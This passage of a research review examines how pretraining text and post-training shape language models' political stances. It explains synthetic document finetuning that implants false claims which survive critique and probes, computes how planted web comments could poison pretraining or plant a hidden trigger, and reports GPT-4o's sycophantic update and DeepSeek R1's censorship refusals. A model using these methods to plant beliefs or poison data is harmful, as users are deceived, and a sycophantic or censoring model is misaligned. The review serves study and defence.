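| Expanded social welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.50 |
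| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.50 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.50 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon2's real figure of 0.88, but the invented model is no firmer on the environment than on migration. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the model and the text share a general direction, but it is little help in explaining why a model is firmer on some topics than on others. Explaining that would require comparing only the strength of the scores and ignoring their direction.

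The correlation also can't show that a model took its views from its own training text rather than from similar text. The four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. Ceron and colleagues compare each model only with its own data, but given their figures for Falcon2 and RefinedWeb, Falcon2's correlation with Dolma 3, which it wasn't trained on, could be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.98. The collections' similarity does help explain why models from different companies lean the same way, since most English web text seems to have much the same political make-up however developers filter it.

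Nor do the scores measure resistance to pressure, only rewording stability. Nobody argued with the models or gave them a contradicting document.

### Law and order

The best evidence about differences between topics comes from a single issue, law and order, which covers policing, criminal justice and surveillance. It has the weak signal and weak stances noted earlier, except in the preference pairs and in Pythia.

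In a comparison of law and order with environmental protection, agreement among the training documents predicts the models' behaviour better than the number of documents does. In both RefinedWeb and the Pile, more documents take a side on law and order than on any other issue except civil and minority rights, so the models' stance on it should be among their firmest if exposure made stances firm. Environmental protection has only about two thirds as many such documents in RefinedWeb, but they agree with each other far more.

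*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which ranks news sources by how much models prefer them, also found that the volume of training text did not predict the ranking. It measured volume by counting how often each source's name appears together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in several public training collections. This measure is crude, because a document can use the phrase to criticise a source, and the collections only approximate what the models learned from.

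Law and order is a less clear example than it first appears. The documents in RefinedWeb and the Pile are more evenly divided on migration (scores of −0.09 and −0.07) than on law and order (−0.13 and −0.16). If agreement among documents predicted how strong a model's stances are, Falcon2 and Pythia would have their weakest stances on migration. Yet law and order is the issue that stands out for weak stances. Pythia doesn't follow that pattern, although its training text is about as divided on law and order as Falcon2's.

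The preference pairs don't match the models' views well either. They lean more clearly against law and order than most of the other datasets, but the OLMo 3 versions trained on them still have a very weak stance. This may be because preference training teaches a model the difference between a better reply and a worse one, so a pair does little to reinforce a leaning that both replies share.

Some of the weakness could come from the measurement. The document classifier was least precise on this issue, at 69%, and errors in both directions pull a score towards zero. The issue also combines separate questions, so firm support for more police on the streets and firm opposition to facial recognition would average out near zero.

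Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 tended to favour law and order rather than stay neutral in the 2024 study, which used the same statements. That study scored only statements on which a model had passed every consistency test, so the results are not directly comparable. If those models learned from web text like the collections above, which lean slightly the other way, something other than the balance of the text must have contributed to their views.

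### Supreme Court cases

A similar comparison with 32 questions instead of eight found a weaker match. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used a survey that asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans whether they agreed with each of 32 Supreme Court decisions, on subjects such as abortion, voting rules and the death penalty. Eight models answered the same questions 30 times each, with the wording and the order of the options varied.

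To measure the opinions in the training text, the researchers searched five public collections for each case's keywords and the parties' names. Llama 3 70B graded each retrieved document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly in favour). In Dolma, an earlier version of the OLMo collection, documents about the ruling that protected gay employees from dismissal averaged 4.75. Those about a ruling on affirmative action averaged 3.12, which could mean that opinions were split or that most documents were neutral.

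The two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, or about 40% and 32% of the variance. With 32 cases, the 95% interval around 0.63 runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.80, so the link is very unlikely to be chance, but most of the variation between cases has some other source. Errors in grading the documents may account for part of that variation, since the grades had a rank correlation of only 0.68 with a human annotator's. Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested, so its leanings could have affected both sides of the comparison.

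Xu and colleagues also compared the models with people, and for most models found no significant correlation with the answers of Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. For GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo, the correlation with three of the text collections was significantly higher than with any of these groups. This is evidence that the match between models and text does not reflect only a general party leaning, because a model with such a leaning should also resemble that party's voters.

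As in the eight-issue study, the match is not specific to a model's own training text. The views of GPT-4o and Gemma correlate significantly with Dolma and two other collections, though their developers have not disclosed the models' training text. BLOOMZ was trained partly on a version of OSCAR, one of those collections, but its views do not correlate significantly with it. The researchers suggest that BLOOMZ's training on text in other languages may explain this.

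They found no significant link with OLMo's post-training data, but they had little chance of detecting one because only 15 of the 32 cases came up in the example replies and only 10 in the preference data. Any effect of post-training on OLMo's answers to the remaining cases must have been indirect, through replies about other subjects.

### State media in the training text

Collections of English training text are too similar to show how the text affects a model's views. Text in different languages can disagree much more, especially about governments that control their country's press. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast in six linked studies, most of them about China.

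Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for long passages shared with two sets of articles: about 531,000 that Chinese newspapers had published from government scripts, and about 199,000 from an app that promotes official content. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

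Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most were copies elsewhere on the web, which a count based on websites alone would miss. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, made such a count in a different collection and found that state media supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages, or about 12% of 1.64%. The shares are much higher in languages with little other text online, at 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. These figures include independent public broadcasters as well as government-controlled outlets.

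Waight and colleagues then changed the training text directly, which neither of the correlation studies did. They gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on ordinary Chinese web pages, followed by standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy, while the version trained on as many ordinary web pages still described it as autocratic.

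The effect persisted after post-training, so pretraining text can set a stance that later training does not remove. But Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so there was little earlier material to counteract the new articles. The experiment doesn't show how much text it would take to reverse a stance that a model already holds firmly. Experiments that train models on new claims and opinions can test that.

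Commercial models answer as one would expect if they had learned from similar text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, after translation into one language. When the questions were about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for other questions. With another model as the judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

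The researchers repeated the comparison in 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

These comparisons hold the model's weights fixed, so differences in post-training between companies cannot explain the results. They do not isolate the effect of state media, because people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for other reasons. In the Llama 2 experiment, even the ordinary Chinese web pages made the answers somewhat more favourable. A developer could also have post-trained a model more thoroughly in English than in other languages.

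The results suggest that researchers need to measure agreement in the data separately for each language. If most Chinese text about China's leaders expresses one view and most English text expresses another, a model can give steady answers within each language that contradict its answers in the other. Moore and colleagues' translation test would count this as inconsistency, but rewording the questions within either language would not reveal it.

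## Experiments that train new claims and opinions into models

To test whether training text causes a model's answers, researchers can train copies of one model on texts that differ in a single respect, then compare the answers. The copies are otherwise the same, so the text must have caused any difference larger than expected by chance. A correlation between training text and answers doesn't show causation, because pretraining and post-training often push a model toward the same answers.

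Waight and colleagues trained models on Chinese state news, but they looked mainly at answers to direct questions. A model that repeats a claim when asked about it might still ignore it in every other task, or drop it at the first objection. Slocum and colleagues tested for both problems. Their main method is synthetic document finetuning, further training on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

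### Three ways to implant a claim

The researchers chose 24 claims and grouped them by how much existing knowledge each would have to override.

| Class | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing the model has read |
| Recent events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Some news coverage |
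| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science, history or everyday knowledge |

The researchers tried to implant each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The simplest was a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

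The researchers also edited the weights directly with AlphaEdit. It locates a layer that links a subject to a fact about it, then changes the weights there so that the model links the subject to a different fact. AlphaEdit handles short statements, so the researchers had to break each claim and its background into single sentences.

For synthetic document finetuning, the researchers started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including reasons for it and some of its consequences. A language model then planned, wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (word fragments) each, including news articles, textbook passages and papers set in that world. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, as in pretraining.

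### One claim through the tests

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F. In the invented background, they also use frozen butter and add vinegar to the batter.

Slocum and colleagues first tested generality, meaning whether the model uses a claim in tasks that don't mention it. They asked the retrained model for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. This cost depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run, and the model used the false temperature in its estimate.

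Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model would keep the new claim when challenged. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they gave a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason. In one published example, Qwen correctly noted that 350°F is the common advice, but after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning it still settled on 450°F, the temperature in the new documents.

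Longer reasoning didn't reliably weaken any of the six claims tested this way. The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The third group of tests used linear probes to examine how the model represented the implanted claim. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers took a standard truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, and applied it to the implanted claim and the fact it replaced. If the training had worked, the probe would label 450°F true and 350°F false.

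Adversarial probes provide a stricter test. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a claim left out of its training. If a probe classifies an implanted false claim as true, the claim resembles something the model learned in the ordinary way, at least as far as a linear classifier can detect.

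### Plausible claims took hold, implausible ones were brittle

The table summarises how claims of each class fared after synthetic document finetuning.

| Class | Used in practical tasks | Survived critique and debate | Fooled standard probes | Fooled adversarial probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Usually | Usually | Usually | All |
| Recent events | Usually | Usually | Usually | 3 of 5 |
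| Subtle falsehoods | Usually | Usually | Usually | None |
| Egregious falsehoods | Less often | Mixed | Less often | None |

The top row is the least impressive result because nothing in the model's training contradicted those claims, and many of the real events were so surprising that the unmodified model already treated the false version as likely. Recent events are a better test. The model's training data included the fact that Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, but after retraining, the model maintained throughout the debate that the amendment had passed 52–48 and attributed this to high turnout in rural counties.

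Prompting produced a much shallower change than retraining. The prompted model used false claims in related tasks about as readily as the retrained one, and even produced misleading results on the standard probes. But when told to answer according to what it actually believed, it correctly reported that the Kansas amendment had failed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to close this gap by training models on documents that follow from facts listed in the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned those facts after repeated objections. Weight editing did poorly on nearly every test, often changing one detail and leaving the rest of the story unchanged.

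Slocum and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which claims a model would adopt. They had the unmodified model choose between the true and false versions of each claim and recorded the probability it gave the false one. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility worked less well. How fully a model adopts a new claim therefore depends heavily on how firmly it already holds the old answer, which researchers can measure before any retraining.

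The adversarial probe results need more caution, because the probes could be detecting something other than falsehood. The synthetic documents use words that express surprise far more than normal web pages do, and one feature the probe relied on responds to whether something is normal or unusual. Including true implanted claims in the probe's training guards against some of this, since the probe then can't tell false claims from true ones just by recognising synthetic text. But separating a false claim from true ones doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false claim.

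### Learning a claim or playing along

A model trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens might only be role-playing. To check, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true. It kept up the claim well when questioned directly, but much less well than the retrained model when told to scrutinise its answers. In invented situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model often abandoned subtle falsehoods and claims about recent events, while the retrained model maintained them.

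They then labelled the training documents as false. One label said the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something untrue, and another attributed it to "Makebelievistan". Llama easily recognised these warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Yet training on the labelled documents implanted plausible claims almost as well as before, and the labels weakened the effect mainly for egregious claims. Training on conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend did not implant the claim, and the model returned to the true answer when the prompt was removed.

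This matters for views that models learn from the web, where a false claim often appears inside an article that debunks it. The results with labels suggest that a disclaimer at the top of a page may do little if the rest of the page treats the claim as true. These experiments didn't test pages that argue against the claim throughout, as a real debunking does.

### What the documents needed to contain

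Direct statements of the claim and consistency with the invented background mattered most, and realism mattered much less. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced invented experts with famous ones or removed names and institutions. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

Training on more documents helped up to a point. Models usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though more documents helped with the egregious claims. Repeating a smaller set was a good substitute for the plausible claims but not for the egregious ones. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that code reviewers skip. With the amount of training held constant, the share of open-ended answers that agreed with this claim fell from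 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 distinct documents many times instead of 40,000 once.

The most useful comparison for this report's question kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed only their variety, from paraphrases of a single background text to documents that came from many different prompts. Variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related tasks. This suggests that a model can learn to state a claim from repeated paraphrases, and that varied documents help it learn what the claim implies.

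Claims learned in English also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, with no loss on open-ended questions. Answers about governments, by contrast, differ between languages, possibly because they draw on large bodies of text that disagree from language to language. For an invented event, there is little other text in any of these languages to contradict the 40,000 training documents.

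### Why connections might protect a view

The inverse-square law is hard to overwrite, perhaps because it is connected to other knowledge or because textbooks constantly repeat it. Comparing the four classes can't separate these explanations, because basic facts tend to be both common and well connected.

Recipes repeatedly give 350°F for baking a cake, but little else depends on that temperature, and Qwen's reasoning still ended at 450°F. The retrained model used the inverse-cube law but rejected it under criticism, as one would expect if it could still recover the old law from many other things it knew. Two examples are thin evidence, and the cake temperature may be connected to more than this, since a cake at 450°F burns on the outside before the middle sets.

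*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training on varied examples helps a model retain a fact through later training. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one after another, using either repeated statements of each fact or varied examples of its use. After the twentieth, they tested whether the model could recall, rephrase, apply and combine the first 19. Accuracy was 2.9% after repeated statements and 36.8% after varied examples.

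Some of that gap may reflect better initial learning, since varied examples resemble the test questions more closely. Even so, the model trained on repeated examples retained almost no usable knowledge. The model trained on varied examples also failed most of the questions, so variety slowed the forgetting but didn't prevent it.

Gupta and colleagues suggest how this might extend to values. They borrow from AGM theory, a formal account of how to revise beliefs when new information contradicts them. In that theory, a reasoner who has to give up a belief gives up the least entrenched one. They propose that the variation in pretraining text could determine how entrenched each belief is, so that a model would hold "vaccines are good for society" more firmly than "technology is an inherent good". This remains a conjecture, and they note that a direct implementation would need to measure contradiction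 and logical consequence inside a neural network, which nobody has a way to do.

### When training texts contradict each other

The documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments all agreed with each other, but real training text often contains conflicting claims. The obvious guess is that a model adopts the claim it sees most often. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a version of OLMo through pretraining and found that the more often a fact appeared, the more likely the model was to recall it. Slocum and colleagues cite Kang and Choi (2023) as evidence that models also favor the more frequent claim when claims conflict.

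Frequency doesn't fully determine which facts a model learns, though. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks what a one-billion-parameter model learns and forgets during training, found that facts that appeared about equally often differed in whether the model learned and retained them. Timing may also matter, since the share of facts learned was highest for those that appeared in the last stretch of training. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that add new text to a finished model, because the added text always comes last.

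*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers an explanation of why a model might favor correct answers even when false ones are just as common. Training pushes a model to predict text as accurately as possible. If correct answers follow a rule and errors are random, the model can improve its predictions by learning the rule, but it has no comparable shortcut for predicting the errors. If the errors follow a rule of their own, correct answers should lose this advantage.

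The experiment trained models on each problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give each answer a probability of 50%. When the wrong answers followed a pattern the model could learn, the probability of the right answer fell from 55% to 43%. The right answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the training text.

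The same work identifies a trap in comparing answers one pair at a time. Suppose half of the texts give the correct answer and the other half spread their errors evenly over N alternatives. A model that copies the frequencies gives

P(correct) = 0.5 and P(each error) = 0.5/N

When the errors are split evenly among ten alternatives, the correct answer appears 50% of the time and each error only 5%. The model would seem to judge truth reliably, although it had only learned which answer was most common.

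Political disputes are closer to the case where both versions follow a rule. Opponents and supporters of euthanasia each have a coherent set of arguments, so a model can predict both, and coherence alone doesn't favour either side. Random errors about a date should cancel out, but the model should still be able to produce an organised minority view when the wording calls for it. These experiments didn't test opinions, but the prediction fits the way models' stances on euthanasia change with the question.

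### Learning which sources to trust

A model could also weigh claims by where they come from. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this using random codes as sources, so that the model's knowledge of real sources couldn't affect the outcome. They replaced the names of famous people with nicknames and trained Pythia 2.8B on questions and answers about those people, along with statements that linked each nickname to a person. Statements that began with one code always matched the answers, and statements that began with another never did.

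The researchers then trained the model on statements about new nicknames, without any questions or answers. The model learned more from the statements with the reliable code, even though nothing in this second round rewarded it for doing so. The effect was small and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. On one test, the model did better with a code it had never seen than with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

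*Taken out of context* (2023) trained a model on text in which two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described the same chatbots differently. The text also included descriptions with no outlet named. When these matched TechNews's descriptions 75%, 90% or 100% of the time, the model learned to give TechNews's version. The style of the text may also affect which claims a model learns. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on conflicting biographies of invented people and, as the title indicates, found that the models preferred formal text.

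Slocum and colleagues, however, found that credible names made no difference. Their documents never contradicted one another, so the model had no conflict to resolve by relying on a source's reputation. A famous name in those documents also didn't help the model predict anything else. In the other two experiments, learning which source was accurate directly improved the model's predictions.

### Opinions planted in web comments

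Most of these experiments add text to a model after pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch with planted text mixed in throughout. The text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they planted 40 short questions and answers and kept 20 more for testing. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

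The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained on clean text. The percentages are the share of all training tokens that were planted.

| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% | Post-trained, 0.01% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
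| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

In the largest base model, planting a hundred times as much text less than doubled the effect. The extra text repeated the same 40 snippets. By a rough calculation, each appeared a few hundred times at the lowest dose and about 25,000 times at the highest.

Post-training then removed most of the preference, although it used only general chat and safety examples with no planted text. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept less than 15%. The largest model's remaining shift of 2 or 3 points is too small to support a strong conclusion.

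In Waight and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the effect of state news outlasted post-training. Their model was trained on thousands of different articles, while these models were trained on 40 snippets repeated many times. This fits the idea that varied text has a more lasting effect, but the two experiments also differ in language, model size, subject and method of measurement, and any of these could explain the different results.

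Graf and colleagues also estimated whether planted comments would reach a training set at all. They found comment sections on 3.4% of sampled web pages. About 72% of simulated comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed. Earlier work found that 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model, which would require attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Shifting a preference seems to take much more. Even the lowest dose in the table amounts to about 10,000 snippets for the largest model, which would require about 8 million attempts. Commercial models train on far more text.

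### From facts to opinions

Almost everything above concerns facts or brand preferences. Slocum and colleagues say they studied isolated factual claims, and that implanting normative beliefs or larger systems of connected beliefs may be different. Their Kansas claim, for example, concerns abortion but only changes what the model reports about a vote. They didn't test whether the model's stance on abortion changed.

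*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* suggests that facts and opinions spread differently. It trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, and separately on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The conversations changed the models' answers to political questions, had a weaker effect on more distant topics, and affected a task that tests for gender bias. The documents made the models' tone on those subjects more positive or negative but didn't change their behaviour in practical tasks.

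Slocum and colleagues found nearly the reverse for plausible facts, which did affect practical tasks. A fact about oven temperature has an obvious use in a recipe, but a document about the harms of factory farming may change how a model describes the industry without giving it guidance on what to suggest when someone asks for a dinner menu. The conversations also resembled the way people use chatbots, so their format could explain some of the advantage.

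Training can instil an attitude without stating it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested this using reactions that imply a belief about oneself, such as being worthless or capable. In three small models, the implied belief became more common by about 14 to 23 percentage points on kinds of test item not used in training. The starting views were weak, however, which may have made them easier to change. Before training, the belief a model chose most often depended on the setting in six of the ten models examined. Kabir and colleagues similarly found that retraining more easily reversed political stances that had already given way under argument.

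Documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and trained them on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a description of how the developer wants the model to behave. They then trained the models on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on which spec the documents had described. If ordinary web text has a similar influence, the same post-training could produce a firm stance on topics where pretraining supplied a clear principle and a weak stance where it supplied conflicting principles.

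## How post-training treats contested topics in released models

A developer who wants a chatbot to condemn slavery but stay neutral on euthanasia has to teach it both kinds of reply and when to use each. Companies do this in post-training, and some publish the rules they train towards. It is harder to tell whether this training changes a model's views or only which views it expresses.

### How training can separate topics

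The simplest method is to train the model on example replies. If the replies condemn slavery and set out both sides on euthanasia, the model learns to answer similar questions in the same way. The examples do not show which topics in between call for which treatment, so the model could either take a position on the right to protest or set out both sides.

Preference pairs can teach the contrast more directly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, each pair contains a preferred reply *a* and a rejected reply *b* to the same prompt. Training reduces

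loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

where π is the probability the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Preferring a balanced reply on euthanasia over a one-sided reply teaches balance. Preferring a plain condemnation of slavery over an evasive reply teaches a verdict.

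A third tool is a reward, a score that training tries to raise for each reply. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward whose parts can be inspected. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria, 89 of which they used in their experiments. A reply's reward is the weighted sum of its scores on these criteria.

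Arguing for a liberal position and arguing for a conservative one are separate criteria, so a reply that argues both sides can receive a different reward from one that argues neither. Suppose each criterion has a weight of 1 and a maximum score of 1. A reply that fully makes both cases receives 2, one that fully makes only one case receives 1, and a refusal receives 0. If both weights are −1 instead, the refusal receives the highest reward.

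Gaebler and colleagues then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring reply from a set of candidates and trained the model on it. All three models they tested became more conservative, even on political topics left out of training. Penalising sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, also made models less sensitive to users' opinions on topics outside the training set.

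The effects of this kind of training spread from topic to topic, so a general push to the left or right is a poor explanation for a model that is firm on women's rights but wavers on euthanasia. Either the training treated the two topics differently, or the model already did before this training.

### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave and gives sample questions with acceptable replies. The October 2025 version treats moral and political questions in several ways.

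| Question or request | What the assistant should do by default |
|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | Answer from the evidence |
| Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that slavery is wrong |
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Say yes, without qualification |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Give laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance |
| Should taxes be increased on the wealthy? | Give the case for and against |
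| Write an argument for a three-storey limit on buildings | Write it |
| A user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate | "Flip an imaginary coin" and name a side |

The assistant should take a firm position on fundamental human rights violations and wherever no valid opposing view exists. On other moral questions, it should generally withhold its opinion. Developers and users can change these defaults, so a company may deploy a chatbot that argues against affirmative action.

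The sample reply in the last row flips a coin. If a model really chose at random whenever a contested question forced a choice, it would look unstable on euthanasia and firm on slavery in the surveys, as OpenAI intended. But the coin flip is only a sample reply, and most of the models in the 2024 survey came from other companies.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises in questions and the limits of the assistant's abilities. The notes list no change to the rules on contested topics.

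Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the answer plainly even if some people dislike it. Anthropic also wants Claude to keep to basic moral norms that most people share, such as opposition to torture and exploitation.

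OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what a model should say about its own opinions. OpenAI's acceptable replies on affirmative action include saying that the assistant has no opinion. Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. Both replies count as abstention in a survey, but a model that gives the second may have a lean it does not state.

Neither company can list every contested question in advance, so the model often has to judge whether reasonable people disagree. That judgement probably draws on pretraining text, which contains many arguments about euthanasia but few defences of slavery. So even if developers apply their rule perfectly, the model could reproduce the pattern of agreement in the training data.

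The rules are also a better guide to what developers want than to what models do. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour, and cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a new set of tests for how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

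### How developers measure political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five questions range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. A charged conservative question calls immigration an invasion and asks why the government doesn't send in the military.

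Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for that
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models were close to neutral on neutral or mildly slanted questions and did worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI gives no results by topic, so the results don't show whether the models are more even-handed on taxes than on abortion. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show political bias, but this is partly because few users ask slanted political questions.

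Anthropic published its own test of political even-handedness in November 2025, as the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and a grading model checks whether the replies are equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 97%, and two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*.

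Even-handedness and stability are different properties, and a test can reward one at the expense of the other. A model that writes an equally good essay for each side of a dispute does well on Anthropic's test but scores 0 on VAL-Bench, which is built from Wikipedia controversies. A model that condemns slavery in both essays is stable but not even-handed, and few people would want it to be even-handed about slavery.

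People's ratings give a better view of individual topics. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate replies on 20 issues, using 200 prompts adapted from real Reddit posts. Participants first gave their own position and did not know which model had written the reply. Default replies from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models won more approval on average from the liberal side. Grok was the exception, with replies that leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. On a few issues, most of the models' replies leaned conservative.

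The researchers also told GPT-5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side and close by acknowledging the disagreement. Approval of these replies differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average. So the model could write answers that both sides approved of about equally, even though its default answers were not received as evenly. This test measures who approves of a reply, which is not quite the same as which side the reply takes.

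### Politically sensitive topics in Chinese models

Trained abstention is easiest to see on topics that a government censors. The Model Spec prohibits refusing a question about Tiananmen Square, or describing the square's monuments without mentioning the 1989 massacre. Chinese rules, by contrast, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, responded to many questions about Tiananmen, Taiwan and China's leaders by refusing to answer or repeating the government's position, but it readily discussed the politics of other countries.

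The refusals almost certainly come from post-training, because web pages about the massacre do not contain apologies that the subject is out of scope. A favourable tone is harder to trace, because Waight and colleagues showed that pretraining on state news can produce one without any deliberate instruction to the assistant.

Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, others could try to undo the refusals. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version further trained on about 40,000 prompts covering roughly 300 censored topics. This version answered questions on these topics, and its mathematics and reasoning scores changed little. This fits the idea that R1 already had the information and had learned to withhold it, although the added training examples could also have supplied some of the facts. A stronger test would ask about censored subjects that those examples never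 mentioned.

### Hedging on human rights

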